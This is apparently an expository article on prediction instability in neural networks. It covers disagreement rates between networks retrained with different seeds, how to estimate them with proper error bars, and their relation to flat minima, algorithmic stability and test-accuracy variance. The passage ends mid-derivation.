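# Disagreement between retrained neural networks as a measure of instability, and its relation to flatness

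## What it means for a network to be unstable under retraining

Prediction instability is the tendency of a neural network's predictions to change when it is retrained by the same recipe. It is easy to miss because overall accuracy often hardly changes. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained a standard image classifier ten times on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They kept the architecture, data and settings the same, so only the randomness in training varied. The ten networks were about 76% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. But on average, two of these networks gave different labels to 15.2% of the test images, or about 7,600 of the 50,000 in ImageNet's usual test set.

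That 15.2% is the disagreement rate, the fraction of test examples on which two trained networks predict different labels. Engineers also call this churn. Disagreement also occurs on datasets other than ImageNet. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) reports 10.7% disagreement on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, between networks that all scored close to 90%. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) adapted one pretrained language model to a range of tasks. Pairs of these models differed on about 5% of the yes-or-no questions in one task and on nearly a third of the items in another, though accuracy also varied considerably in the second task.

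*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) lists churn, model multiplicity, predictive multiplicity and the Rashomon effect as names for this phenomenon. Its practical concern is that when two models recommend different actions and only one action is possible, it is unclear which to take. In credit scoring or medicine, this becomes a question of fairness. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) classes the random seed among a developer's arbitrary choices, whose effect on the model nobody knows until after training. An applicant rejected by a bank's model could reasonably complain if the same model would have accepted them after another training run.

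### What varies between two runs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and a set of examples whose correct labels are known. A loss function scores the network's output on each example, giving a high loss to a confident wrong answer and a low loss to a confident right one. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes which direction to move the weights to lower the loss on a small batch of examples, moves them a short way in that direction, and repeats with the next batch. The learning rate controls the size of each step. A training run is the whole process from random weights to finished network.

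Chance determines a training run's starting weights, the order of the examples and, in many recipes, how the program crops or flips each picture and which parts of the network it switches off for a step. The program draws all of this from a pseudo-random number generator, which starts from a number called the random seed. The same seed gives the same draws, but it doesn't guarantee identical runs because, as Summers and Dinneen point out, some low-level routines on graphics processors give very slightly different results each time and accept no seed. They can only be turned off, which slows training somewhat.

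Retraining means running the same training procedure again with a different seed. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, treat runs that differ only in the seed as independent replicates of one procedure, as a laboratory treats repeated measurements. This view is also useful for instability, because a trained network always gives the same label to the same picture. Strictly speaking, instability is therefore a property of the training procedure, and observing it takes at least two runs.

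Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the same share on examples it has never seen. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error, or the corresponding difference in loss. A large network can often fit every training example, in which case its gap in error equals its test error. But Johnson and Zhang (2023) note in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* that training on big datasets commonly stops at a fixed budget rather than at a perfect fit. Test error and the gap then differ, and something that predicts one need not predict the other.

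### Flat and sharp minima

It helps to picture the loss as a landscape. Every possible setting of the weights is a place on the map, and the training loss at that setting is the height of the ground. Training walks downhill. A minimum is a low point from which every small step leads up, or at least not down, and the region around it where the loss stays low is its basin. (The real map has millions of dimensions, so the picture misleads in places, but the vocabulary comes from it.)

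Large networks have many minima where the training loss is close to zero, so which one a run reaches depends on the seed and on settings such as the learning rate. These minima differ in shape. Small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss at a flat minimum but raise it steeply at a sharp one.

Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, describe the flat-minima hypothesis as the most popular explanation of why networks trained by SGD do well on new data. The hypothesis is that SGD tends to end up in flat minima and that flat minima generalise well. The second claim goes back to work by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in the 1990s and remains in dispute. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, treats the link as a heuristic and notes that one can change a network's sharpness at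 will by rescaling its weights, without changing its outputs. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports cases where the sharper minimum generalised better.

### Three meanings of "stable"

*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) describes the common belief that flatter solutions are more stable and generalise better, and calls this intuition "rather questionable". Part of the trouble is that researchers use the word "stable" for at least three different properties.

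One kind of stability is whether a network's predictions stay similar when it is retrained with a different seed. Summers and Dinneen borrow the idea from numerical analysis, where an algorithm is stable if a small change to its input makes only a small change to its output. Here the input is the set of starting weights and the output is the trained network. Prediction instability means that a small change to the starting weights causes a large change in the trained network's predictions. The disagreement rate is one way to measure it.

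Algorithmic stability is an older idea that concerns changes to the training data. In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) asked how much the result of learning changes when one training example is removed or replaced. In the strictest version, uniform stability, removing any one example from any training set of m examples changes the loss on any possible example by at most β. They call an algorithm stable if β shrinks in proportion to 1/m as m grows.

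The connection with generalisation is surprisingly direct. Train on a set S and measure the loss on a fresh example z′. On average this is the test loss. Now put z′ into the training set in place of one of the old examples, call the new set S′, train again, and measure the loss on z′ once more. This time z′ is a training example like any other, so on average the result is the training loss. Hence

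$$\mathbb{E}[\text{test loss} - \text{training loss}] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(A_S, z') - \ell(A_{S'}, z')],$$

where A_S is the model that the algorithm produces from S and ℓ is its loss on an example. If swapping one example hardly changes the model's losses, the expected gap must be small.

This argument doesn't involve a random seed. Bousquet and Elisseeff considered only deterministic algorithms, and *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) later extended the theory to algorithms that make random choices. A procedure can be algorithmically stable without producing networks that agree across seeds, and vice versa. If every source of randomness is fixed, two runs on the same data agree perfectly, even if changing one example would greatly change the outcome. If a procedure skips training and outputs the random starting weights, the data have no influence,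 so it is as stable as possible in the algorithmic sense, but two seeds still disagree widely. Real training lies between these extremes, but they show why one cannot plug a low disagreement rate into a theorem about algorithmic stability.

Some studies change the whole training set between runs, rather than one example. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retrained a classifier of drug-like molecules on random resamples of its training data. Between two retrainings, accuracy moved by 1.8 percentage points, while the predicted class changed for 16.1% of the test molecules. These figures resemble the ImageNet result, but they reflect the change in data as well as the seed. Averaging several networks trained with different seeds on the same resample did not reliably reduce this churn across the paper's datasets, which suggests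 that much of it came from the data.

Johnson and Zhang define a separate quantity for each of the two influences. Inconsistency measures how much the output probabilities differ between networks trained on the same data. What they call "instability" measures how much the predictions, averaged over many seeds, change when the training set is redrawn. "Data instability" is a safer name for this second quantity.

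Finally, dynamical stability describes whether an optimiser stays at a minimum once it is there. *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning* (Wu, Ma and E, 2018) uses this idea to work out which minima SGD can reach at a given learning rate and batch size. At a minimum where the network fits every training example perfectly, the gradient is zero on every batch, so weights placed exactly there would not move. If the weights are slightly displaced from a sharp minimum, each step overshoots by more than the last until they leave it. Near a flat minimum, the steps shrink and the weights settle back. A higher learning rate therefore rules out more of the sharp minima. For SGD, stability also depends on how much the curvature differs between training examples, since each batch contains only some of them.

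*Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which plain gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step, was converging to a minimum. When the experimenters switched to SGD shortly before the end, the weights moved away and settled in a different minimum with a slightly lower test error. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reviews evidence that, contrary to the simple theory, large networks often cross the stability boundary without training breaking down.

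Of the three properties, only dynamical stability is inherently tied to flatness. The claim that flat minima are more stable is nearly a theorem if "stable" means that an optimiser can stay there. It is a much stronger claim if "stable" means that a second run would give the same answers, because dynamical stability involves neither a second run nor test data. Two runs can each settle in a dynamically stable minimum and still label thousands of photographs differently.

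### How disagreement became a measure of generalisation

Madani and colleagues used disagreement between models to estimate error in 2004, as Bhojanapalli and colleagues mention. Disagreement later became better known as an engineering problem. In 2016, *Launch and Iterate*, by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, described "The Curse of Version 2.0", in which a team retrains a product's model with new data or features and many predictions change for no benefit. These changes confuse users and disrupt any software that depends on the old predictions. They also make progress hard to measure. If accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, churn (the share of predictions that change) can be anywhere from 1% to 19%. At 1%, labelling ten of the changed examples is enough to show that the new model is better, while at 19% it takes almost a thousand.

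Cormier and colleagues also linked churn to algorithmic stability. They proved that if β shrinks in proportion to 1/m, a smoothed version of the expected churn between models trained on independent datasets shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m. Their examples of algorithms with this property are support vector machines and similar methods, not deep networks, so the theorem gives little reason to expect low churn from the ImageNet classifiers.

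Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that two networks trained to zero training error on separate datasets disagree about as often as each is wrong. Jiang and colleagues found in 2021 that the same holds when the two networks share their training data and differ only in the seed. Jiang and Baek (2022) explain in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement* that one can therefore estimate test error by training twice and counting the disagreements on unlabelled examples, which avoids the cost of labelling.

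In 2023 Johnson and Zhang measured inconsistency and sharpness, the opposite of flatness, on the same networks. They found that inconsistency was generally the better predictor of the generalisation gap.

These lines of work raise the question of whether flatness makes retrained networks agree, and the separate question of whether agreement shows that they generalise. Flatness could plausibly lead to agreement if two runs end near each other in one wide basin, because the small difference in their weights should then matter little. But two seeds may well lead to basins far apart, and flatness describes the loss on training examples, whereas disagreement concerns new ones. Disagreement is good evidence of error, since two networks that give different labels to a picture cannot both be right. Agreement is weaker evidence that they generalise, because both networks may make the same mistake.

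## How disagreement is calculated and how precise it is

Let h(x) be the label that network h gives to example x. The disagreement rate of two networks, h and h′, on N test examples is then

$$\hat D(h,h') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[h(x_n)\neq h'(x_n)],$$

where the symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. This estimates D(h,h′), the probability that the two networks differ on a fresh example from the same source.

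D(h,h′) describes one pair of networks, and another pair from the same recipe will give a somewhat different figure. Describing the recipe itself requires the expected rate E[D(h,h′)], which is the average over all pairs of independent runs. The claim in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) that disagreement equals test error concerns this expected rate, not every pair.

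### What the error rate allows

Suppose networks A and B each get two of ten test pictures wrong, so both have an error rate e of 20%. If A is wrong on pictures 1 and 2, the disagreement rate depends on which two pictures B gets wrong.

| B's errors | Pictures on which A and B differ | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, with the same wrong labels as A | none | 0% |
| 1 and 2, with other wrong labels | 1, 2 | 20% |
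| 2 and 3, with A's wrong label on 2 | 1, 3 | 20% |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |

If two networks each have error rate e, their disagreement rate can be anything from 0 to 2e. It can't be higher because two networks can differ on a picture only if at least one of them is wrong about it. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove more generally that disagreement is at most the sum of the two error rates. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, gives the minimum as the difference between the two rates, so networks with errors of 10% and 12% must disagree on at least 2% of examples.

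A natural benchmark is the disagreement expected if the two networks made their errors independently. In a task with two classes, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If their errors are independent and their accuracies are a and a′, the probability of this is a(1−a′) + a′(1−a), which is 18% for two networks that are each 90% accurate. *Deep Ensembles* (2019), a study of why it helps to combine separately trained networks, uses the disagreement produced by such random errors as an idealised upper limit at a given accuracy.

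Retrained networks can disagree far less than this benchmark. Two independent classifiers with 76% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes would disagree on about 42% of images, but Bhojanapalli and colleagues' retrained networks disagreed on 15.2%. These networks agreed on the other 84.8% of images but can both have been right on at most about 76%, so they gave the same wrong label to at least about 9%.

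### Averaging over several runs

The usual way to estimate the expected rate is as follows:

1. Train M networks by the same procedure with different seeds.
2. Record the label that each network gives to every test example.
3. Calculate the disagreement rate for each of the M(M−1)/2 pairs.
4. Average these rates.

In symbols,

$$\hat D_M = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\hat D(h_i,h_j).$$

Ten runs give 45 pairs, but there is no need to go through them one by one, because only the vote counts matter. If k_c of the M networks give an example the label c, the share of pairs that disagree on that example is

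$$1-\sum_c \frac{k_c(k_c-1)}{M(M-1)}.$$

Averaging this over the test examples gives the same estimate. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead measure the share of pairs that agree, which they call self-consistency. They typically train 101 models, each on a random resample of the training data, so their figures include the effect of changing the data.

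If five networks vote 4 to 1 on an example, four of the ten pairs include the network in the minority, so 40% of pairs disagree. The formula 2q(1−q) gives the probability that two runs differ when q is the true probability that a run gives the majority label. But if q is estimated as 0.8 from the same five votes, the formula gives 32%, which is too low. Using this estimate is equivalent to drawing two of the five networks with replacement, and 5 of the 25 possible draws compare a network with itself, so they can never count as disagreements.

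Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024) show in *How many classifiers do we need?* that the shortcut yields (M−1)/M times the average over distinct pairs. The result is therefore 1% too low with M = 100 runs, but 50% too low with M = 2. Multiplying it by M/(M−1) corrects the bias.

### How large the error is

The estimate depends on which examples happened to be in the test set and on which runs happened to come out of training.

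For a single pair of networks, each test example counts as 1 if their predictions differ and 0 if they match, so the standard error from the test set is √(D(1−D)/N), where D is the disagreement rate and N is the number of test examples. With 10,000 examples and a rate of 5%, this is about 0.22 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 4.6% to 5.4%. With 1,000 examples it is 0.69 points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 6%.

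Training more networks reduces this error only up to a point, because every pair is compared on the same test examples. Suppose that one example in ten is a toss-up, on which half of all pairs disagree, and that all networks agree on the rest. The expected rate is again 5%. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error for a test set of 10,000 examples would be 0.15 percentage points, because the number of toss-ups in the test set varies by chance.

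The error from the runs is easier to underestimate because pairs that share a run are not independent. If one of ten networks is unusual, it raises all nine of the disagreement rates that involve it. Let σ₁² be the variance, from run to run, of a network's average disagreement with all the others. Kim and colleagues show that when the number of runs M is large, the variance of the estimate is approximately 4σ₁²/M, leaving aside the error from the test set. The standard error therefore shrinks like 1/√M, although the number of pairs grows like M².

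The exact variance formula for averages of this type, called U-statistics, shows that the 45 pairs from ten runs give as much precision as 5 to 45 independent pairs, depending on how much runs differ in their average disagreement with other runs. Treating the pairs as 45 independent measurements can give a standard error only a third of its true size.

The remedy is to treat the run as the unit of measurement. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a study of language models trained by reinforcement learning, does this explicitly and never counts prompts or sampled responses as independent retrainings. To compare two training methods with matched runs, it resamples the runs 20,000 times, picks the same runs for both methods each time, and takes its interval from the spread of the results. The same approach works for disagreement if one excludes pairs that consist of two copies of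 the same run, because they would bring back the downward bias.

Resampling is crude with only a handful of runs, and the same paper fits its more elaborate statistical model only to experiments with at least eight. The spread across runs also leaves out sampling error from the test set. For example, Bhojanapalli and colleagues report a churn of 7.96% on CIFAR-10, ±0.22 points over five runs, and the ±0.22 does not include that error.

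### Correcting for accuracy

Since the possible range of disagreement depends on the error rate, it helps to divide one by the other. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, define the disagreement-error ratio as

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[D(h,h')]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{test error}]}.$$

The disagreement-error ratio (DER) lies between 0 and 2. The ImageNet networks have a DER of about 0.63 (15.2/24), while the CIFAR-10 networks with an error of 8.34% have one of about 0.95. So the ImageNet networks disagree almost twice as often, but considerably less in proportion to their errors. Theisen and colleagues introduced the DER to predict how much a majority vote among several networks would reduce the error. They prove that, under a mild condition, the relative reduction in error can't exceed the DER.

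Another common correction is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that psychologists developed for human raters. It equals 1 − D/(1−p), where p is the expected agreement if the two networks chose labels independently, each with its own overall label frequencies. In a task with 1,000 equally common classes, p is about 0.001, so kappa is almost equal to 1 − D, the uncorrected agreement.

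Error consistency applies kappa to whether each network is right or wrong, rather than to its labels. Two binary classifiers that are each 90% accurate and disagree on 10% of examples score 1 − 10/18, or 0.44, because independent errors would produce 18% disagreement. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that the score still depends on how accurate the two classifiers are and is undefined when both are perfect.

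### Worst cases instead of averages

Average disagreement between pairs of models doesn't show how many examples are affected. The literature on predictive multiplicity, which studies equally good models that make different predictions, mostly uses worst-case measures. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) starts from a baseline model and considers every competing model whose error is nearly as low. Ambiguity is the share of examples whose predicted label at least one competitor would change. Discrepancy is the largest share that any single competitor would change. In the paper's results for linear models that predict reoffending, with an error tolerance of 1%, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%.

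Another measure is ambiguity, the share of examples on which at least two networks in a retrained set differ. Unlike the expected disagreement rate, it grows with the number of runs, so an ambiguity figure means little without that number. In the toss-up example above, expected disagreement is 5% however many networks are trained, but expected ambiguity is 5% with two runs and 9.4% with five, and it approaches 10% as more are added. Suppose that under a second procedure half of the examples are slightly unstable, with one pair of networks in ten disagreeing on each. The disagreement rate is again 5%, but ambiguity approaches 50%.

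The Rashomon set is the set of all near-optimal models. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Allocation Multiplicity* that nobody can list this set for a complex model class such as neural networks, and that changing the seed is one way to sample from it. If the retrained networks all belong to the set, the ambiguity of the whole set is at least as high as theirs and may be much higher.

### Comparing probabilities instead of labels

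Most classifiers produce a probability for each class, and the label is the class with the highest probability. The disagreement rate compares only these labels, whereas "soft" measures compare the probabilities.

Johnson and Zhang base inconsistency on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

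The KL divergence between two predicted distributions p and q is zero when they are equal, has no upper limit, and generally changes if p and q are swapped. Inconsistency is this divergence averaged over pairs of networks trained on the same data, over test examples and over possible training sets. To estimate it on CIFAR-10, Johnson and Zhang trained eight networks on each of four disjoint training sets and compared networks within each set. They also estimated data instability from these 32 networks by averaging the predictions within each set and comparing the averages between sets.

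The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. For two networks, it averages the KL divergence of each network's probabilities from the mean of the two, and it can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69. Bhojanapalli and colleagues use a third measure, surrogate churn. They divide each network's probabilities by its highest one, raise the results to a power α, and take half the sum of the absolute differences between the two networks. As α grows, surrogate churn approaches ordinary churn.

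Hard and soft measures can come apart completely. In both rows of this table two networks classify one example into class A or B.

| Probability of A from each network | Same label? | KL (first from second) | KL (second from first) | Jensen-Shannon | Surrogate churn, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | no | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 and 0.51 | yes | 0.62 | 1.57 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

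In the first row, the networks give nearly identical probabilities but different labels. In the second, one network is almost certain and the other is very unsure, but their labels match, so the disagreement rate doesn't count the example. One example like the second adds more KL divergence than 700 like the first. A change in training that makes networks more confident could therefore raise one measure and lower the other. Johnson and Zhang expect the two to differ most on complex data such as ImageNet, where networks are harder to train to high confidence.

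Label-based and soft measures suit different purposes. If someone will act on the label, a shift in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 matters to the person affected because it flips the label. Soft measures also depend on a network's overall confidence. Doubling all its raw scores changes the KL divergence but leaves every label the same.

Comparing predicted labels is useless for some systems. A model that predicts whether a user will click on an advertisement may give a probability of 2.0% in one run and 2.4% in another. Both predicted labels are "no click", so the disagreement rate would be zero, even though the system uses these probabilities to rank and price advertisements. *On the Factory Floor* (2022), which describes Google's advertising models, uses the relative prediction difference, which is the absolute difference between the two predictions divided by their average. In this example,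 it is 0.4/2.2, or about 18%. The paper reports values as high as 20% for deep models. According to *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (2022), duplicate models can differ this much on individual examples even when their average loss is identical.

Finally, one can compare networks by their raw scores. For two classes, the logit gap is the difference between a network's two scores before it converts them to probabilities. The sign of the gap determines the label, and its size reflects the network's confidence. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, trained 100 small networks in each of several settings to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart. They compared the distribution of each network's gaps over the test set with the distribution for the average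 of the other 99 networks. Their measure, the trimming level, is the share of the distribution one has to remove before a statistical test no longer detects a difference. Two networks with similar accuracy and churn could still have different trimming levels, because one had low confidence on many more pictures. A follow-up by Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, uses the trimming level to suggest how many runs one needs before their average reliably represents the training procedure.

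These tests complement the disagreement rate but can't replace it, since they don't account for which gap belongs to which picture. If two networks had the same collection of gaps but on different pictures, the test would show no difference, even though the networks might disagree on many labels.

### What to report

A disagreement rate is hard to interpret or compare without the following details.

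- What differed between the runs. Jiang and colleagues label their experiments by whether the starting weights, the order of the data or the data themselves changed. When they changed the data together with the starting weights, they split the training set into two halves, so each network also had fewer examples to learn from. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* also separates the seed from low-level differences in floating-point computation. In *Observational Multiplicity* by George, Needell and Ustun (2025), only the training labels are drawn again, which measures something else entirely.
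- How many runs there were, and an interval that treats runs, not pairs, as the independent units. If only two networks were trained, there is no way to tell how much the rate varies from pair to pair.
- Which examples the networks labelled, how many there were, and whether they came from the same source as the training data. Training examples don't belong among them, because networks that fit these perfectly agree on all of them.
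- The accuracy of the runs, with its spread, so that readers can work out the DER and the independent-errors benchmark.
- The exact formula for any soft measure. *Deep Ensembles* gives a Jensen-Shannon figure of 0.384 for independent runs on unfamiliar images, but its formula adds up the divergences of five networks from their mean, so the figure is not comparable with an average over pairs.
- How the instability is spread over examples, if the predictions concern people. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) shows how widely the predicted risk for the same patient varies over 100 trainings and how often the resulting decision flips, with separate results for a change of seed alone and for resampled data. The flips concentrate near the threshold for treatment. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine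 learning based estimation* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a procedure counts as stable only if its predictions are stable at every point of a held-out set.

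## Where the disagreement comes from, and why accuracy can stay the same

A training run draws on several sources of randomness. Summers and Dinneen tested whether each adds its own share of the disagreement by giving every source a separate seed. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 a hundred times with only the starting weights varying, another hundred times with only the order of the examples varying, and so on. Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a 32-layer classifier and five runs per setting. The table shows how often two runs disagreed.

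| What differed between the runs | 14-layer network | 32-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10.7% | 7.96% |
| Starting weights only | 10.7% | 7.87% |
| Order of the examples only | 10.6% | – |
| Random crops and flips only | 10.7% | – |
| Order, crops and flips | – | 5.74% |
| Hardware arithmetic only | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 10.6% | – |

Apart from the hardware row, the figures for the 32-layer network come from ordinary processors, which repeat their arithmetic exactly. With every seed fixed, two runs on these processors agreed on every picture. On graphics processors, the weights of two runs with the same seeds differed within 100 steps.

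### One bit is enough

In the 14-layer network, each source alone caused about as much disagreement as all of them together. This was true even of the graphics processor's arithmetic, which in one test changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003%.

Summers and Dinneen then looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They changed the last bit of one weight in the first layer, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs that differed only in that bit, accuracy after one epoch (one pass through the training data) was 25.74% and 25.56%. After three epochs it was 41.27% and 30.85%. Both networks finished at about 90%. Across a hundred runs with one-bit changes, pairs disagreed on 10.6% of the test pictures.

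The same happened on ImageNet, where one-bit changes produced 20.6% disagreement and full reseeding produced 20.7%. In a small language model, the figures were 17.7% and 17.4%. The sources have such similar effects because anything that changes the weights at all sets off the same instability. Handwritten digits were a partial exception, with 0.30% disagreement after a one-bit change and 0.56% when everything varied.

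The instability arises because each training step depends on the current weights. Two slightly different networks therefore take slightly different steps, which can increase the difference between them. A linear classifier with the usual loss has no separate minima, so its steps lead back to the same minimum. Summers and Dinneen found that one-bit changes to such a classifier altered none of its test predictions, but that adding a single hidden layer made training unstable.

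In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) isolated this feedback from all other randomness. They copied a partly trained network, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both on identical batches. Changing a single weight early in training reliably sent the copies to different basins, as shown by a rise in loss along the straight line between their final weights, but the same change later in training did not. Training was more stable with wider or shallower networks, or when the learning rate increased more gradually at the start, but none of these changes removed the early instability. So two runs that start from almost identical random weights may not settle near each other in one wide basin.

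Summers and Dinneen, however, didn't find the beginning of training especially sensitive. Runs that were identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs still varied almost as much in final accuracy as runs that differed from the start. The two results are compatible because Kwok and colleagues made one change and kept everything else the same, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue from epoch 50 to the end.

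### Starting weights or data order?

In the 32-layer network, using the same starting weights reduced disagreement from 7.96% to 5.74%, while using the same data order, crops and flips hardly reduced it. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, notes that *Deep Ensembles* also found that starting weights mattered more than data order when the learning rate was below its best value.

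Other studies found that starting weights and data order matter about equally, though they measured variation in scores rather than disagreement. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports similar effects for both. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) describes an experiment that combined every seed for the starting weights with every seed for the data order. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) summarises the result of that experiment as an equal contribution from both. But in fine-tuning, only the final classification layer starts from random weights, so this result is weak evidence about training from scratch.

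Training length may explain part of the conflict, because it changed the result when Jordan repeated Summers and Dinneen's experiment. After one epoch, varying a single source of randomness gave 25–40% less variance in accuracy than varying all of them. After 64 epochs, the standard deviation was 0.158 percentage points when only the starting weights varied and 0.160 when everything did. Jordan also multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001, which caused disagreement on 7.0–7.5% of pictures in short training runs, compared with about 8.5% for entirely different seeds. After 128 epochs, the figures were 5.14% and 5.19%.

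One plausible explanation is that disagreement has an upper limit. Two runs can drift apart only until they are as different as any other two runs of the same training recipe. Long training at a high learning rate brings them to this limit whatever their initial difference was. With shorter training or a lower learning rate, runs that start from completely different weights end up disagreeing more than runs that start closer together. No experiment has tested this explanation across all the settings in which the findings conflict.

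### More good models, less disagreement

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) asked whether a source of randomness that yields many good models also yields more disagreement among them. They trained 100 networks per setting while varying the starting weights, the order of the batches, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. From each 100, they kept the networks whose accuracy was within a chosen margin, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, of the best.

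On three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights usually produced the fewest good models, but these had the highest ambiguity (the share of examples on which at least two models differ). Varying the batch order or dropout produced more good models with lower ambiguity, even though adding models to a set never lowers its ambiguity.

The number of good models depends mainly on how widely their accuracies are spread, because a wider spread leaves fewer models close to the best one. On a dataset of spoken letters, for example, the standard deviation of accuracy at the smallest batch size was 1.6 points when the starting weights varied and 0.9 when dropout did. The spread doesn't determine whether the good models make the same mistakes.

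The choice of source made much less difference on images. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 but usually stayed below 20% on a simpler set of clothing images. Apicella and colleagues can't tell whether the data or the architecture explains the contrast with the tabular results, because they used a different architecture for each type of data. They also used a learning rate of 0.001 for the tabular networks and 0.1 for the image networks. The lower rate may have helped preserve the influence of the starting weights.

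Resampling the training data, as Prastalo and Jablonka did, also causes variation. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* found that resampling caused more variation in scores than any other source, and that starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance. The paper attributes much of the variation from resampling to the limited size of the test set, so a network with a higher score may not be better.

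### Do lucky seeds produce better networks?

Jordan investigated this by training a 9-layer CIFAR-10 image classifier 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, including zero epochs (no training).

| Training length | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Best run minus worst run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 epochs | 1.87 points | 13.2 points |
| 4 epochs | 0.56 points | 6.6 points |
| 16 epochs | 0.19 points | 1.7 points |
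| 64 epochs | 0.15 points | 1.4 points |

After 64 epochs, average accuracy was 94.42%, but some seeds gave more than 95%. Jordan split the 10,000 test pictures in half to find out whether those seeds had produced better networks. The runs that scored in the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. After four epochs, by contrast, runs that did well on one half tended to do well on the other.

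The reason is that fully trained networks make nearly independent errors on different pictures. If a run gets one picture wrong, this barely changes the chance that it gets another wrong. (This is a different kind of independence from the benchmark for disagreement, which concerns two networks' errors on the same picture.)

Jordan gives two pictures as an example. After 64 epochs, 36.2% of the runs classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the errors were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of the runs would have classified both correctly, and 21.83% did. Among the nearly 50 million pairs of pictures in the test set, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

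A run's score therefore behaves like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, with a differently weighted coin for each picture. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get picture i wrong and n is the number of pictures, independent tosses give

$$\text{Var}(\text{test accuracy})=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

For the 64-epoch networks, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. At four epochs, it predicts 0.22 points, far below the observed 0.56.

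Jordan proves that the excess over this prediction, multiplied by n/(n−1), is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on unlimited similar pictures. For the 64-epoch networks, the rounded figures give a standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points, and Jordan reports 0.033. At four epochs the estimate is 0.52 points, so some of those networks really were better than others. Across a thousand ImageNet runs, the standard deviation was 0.118 points on the test set but only 0.034 in true accuracy, much like the result for full training on CIFAR-10.

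### How disagreement determines the spread of scores

For tasks with two classes, the probability that two independent runs disagree on an example is exactly twice the coin-toss variance for that example. Let qᵢ be the probability that a run labels example i positive. The run is wrong with probability qᵢ if the true label is negative and 1 − qᵢ if it is positive, so the variance of its error is qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) in either case. Two independent runs disagree on the example with probability dᵢ = 2qᵢ(1 − qᵢ).

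If errors on different examples are independent, their variances add up, so

$$\text{Var}(\text{test accuracy})=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i(1-q_i)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i}{2}=\frac{D}{2n},$$

where D is the expected disagreement rate on the test set. If the runs also differ in true accuracy, that adds a second term. A decomposition that Jordan proves gives, on average over random test sets of size n,

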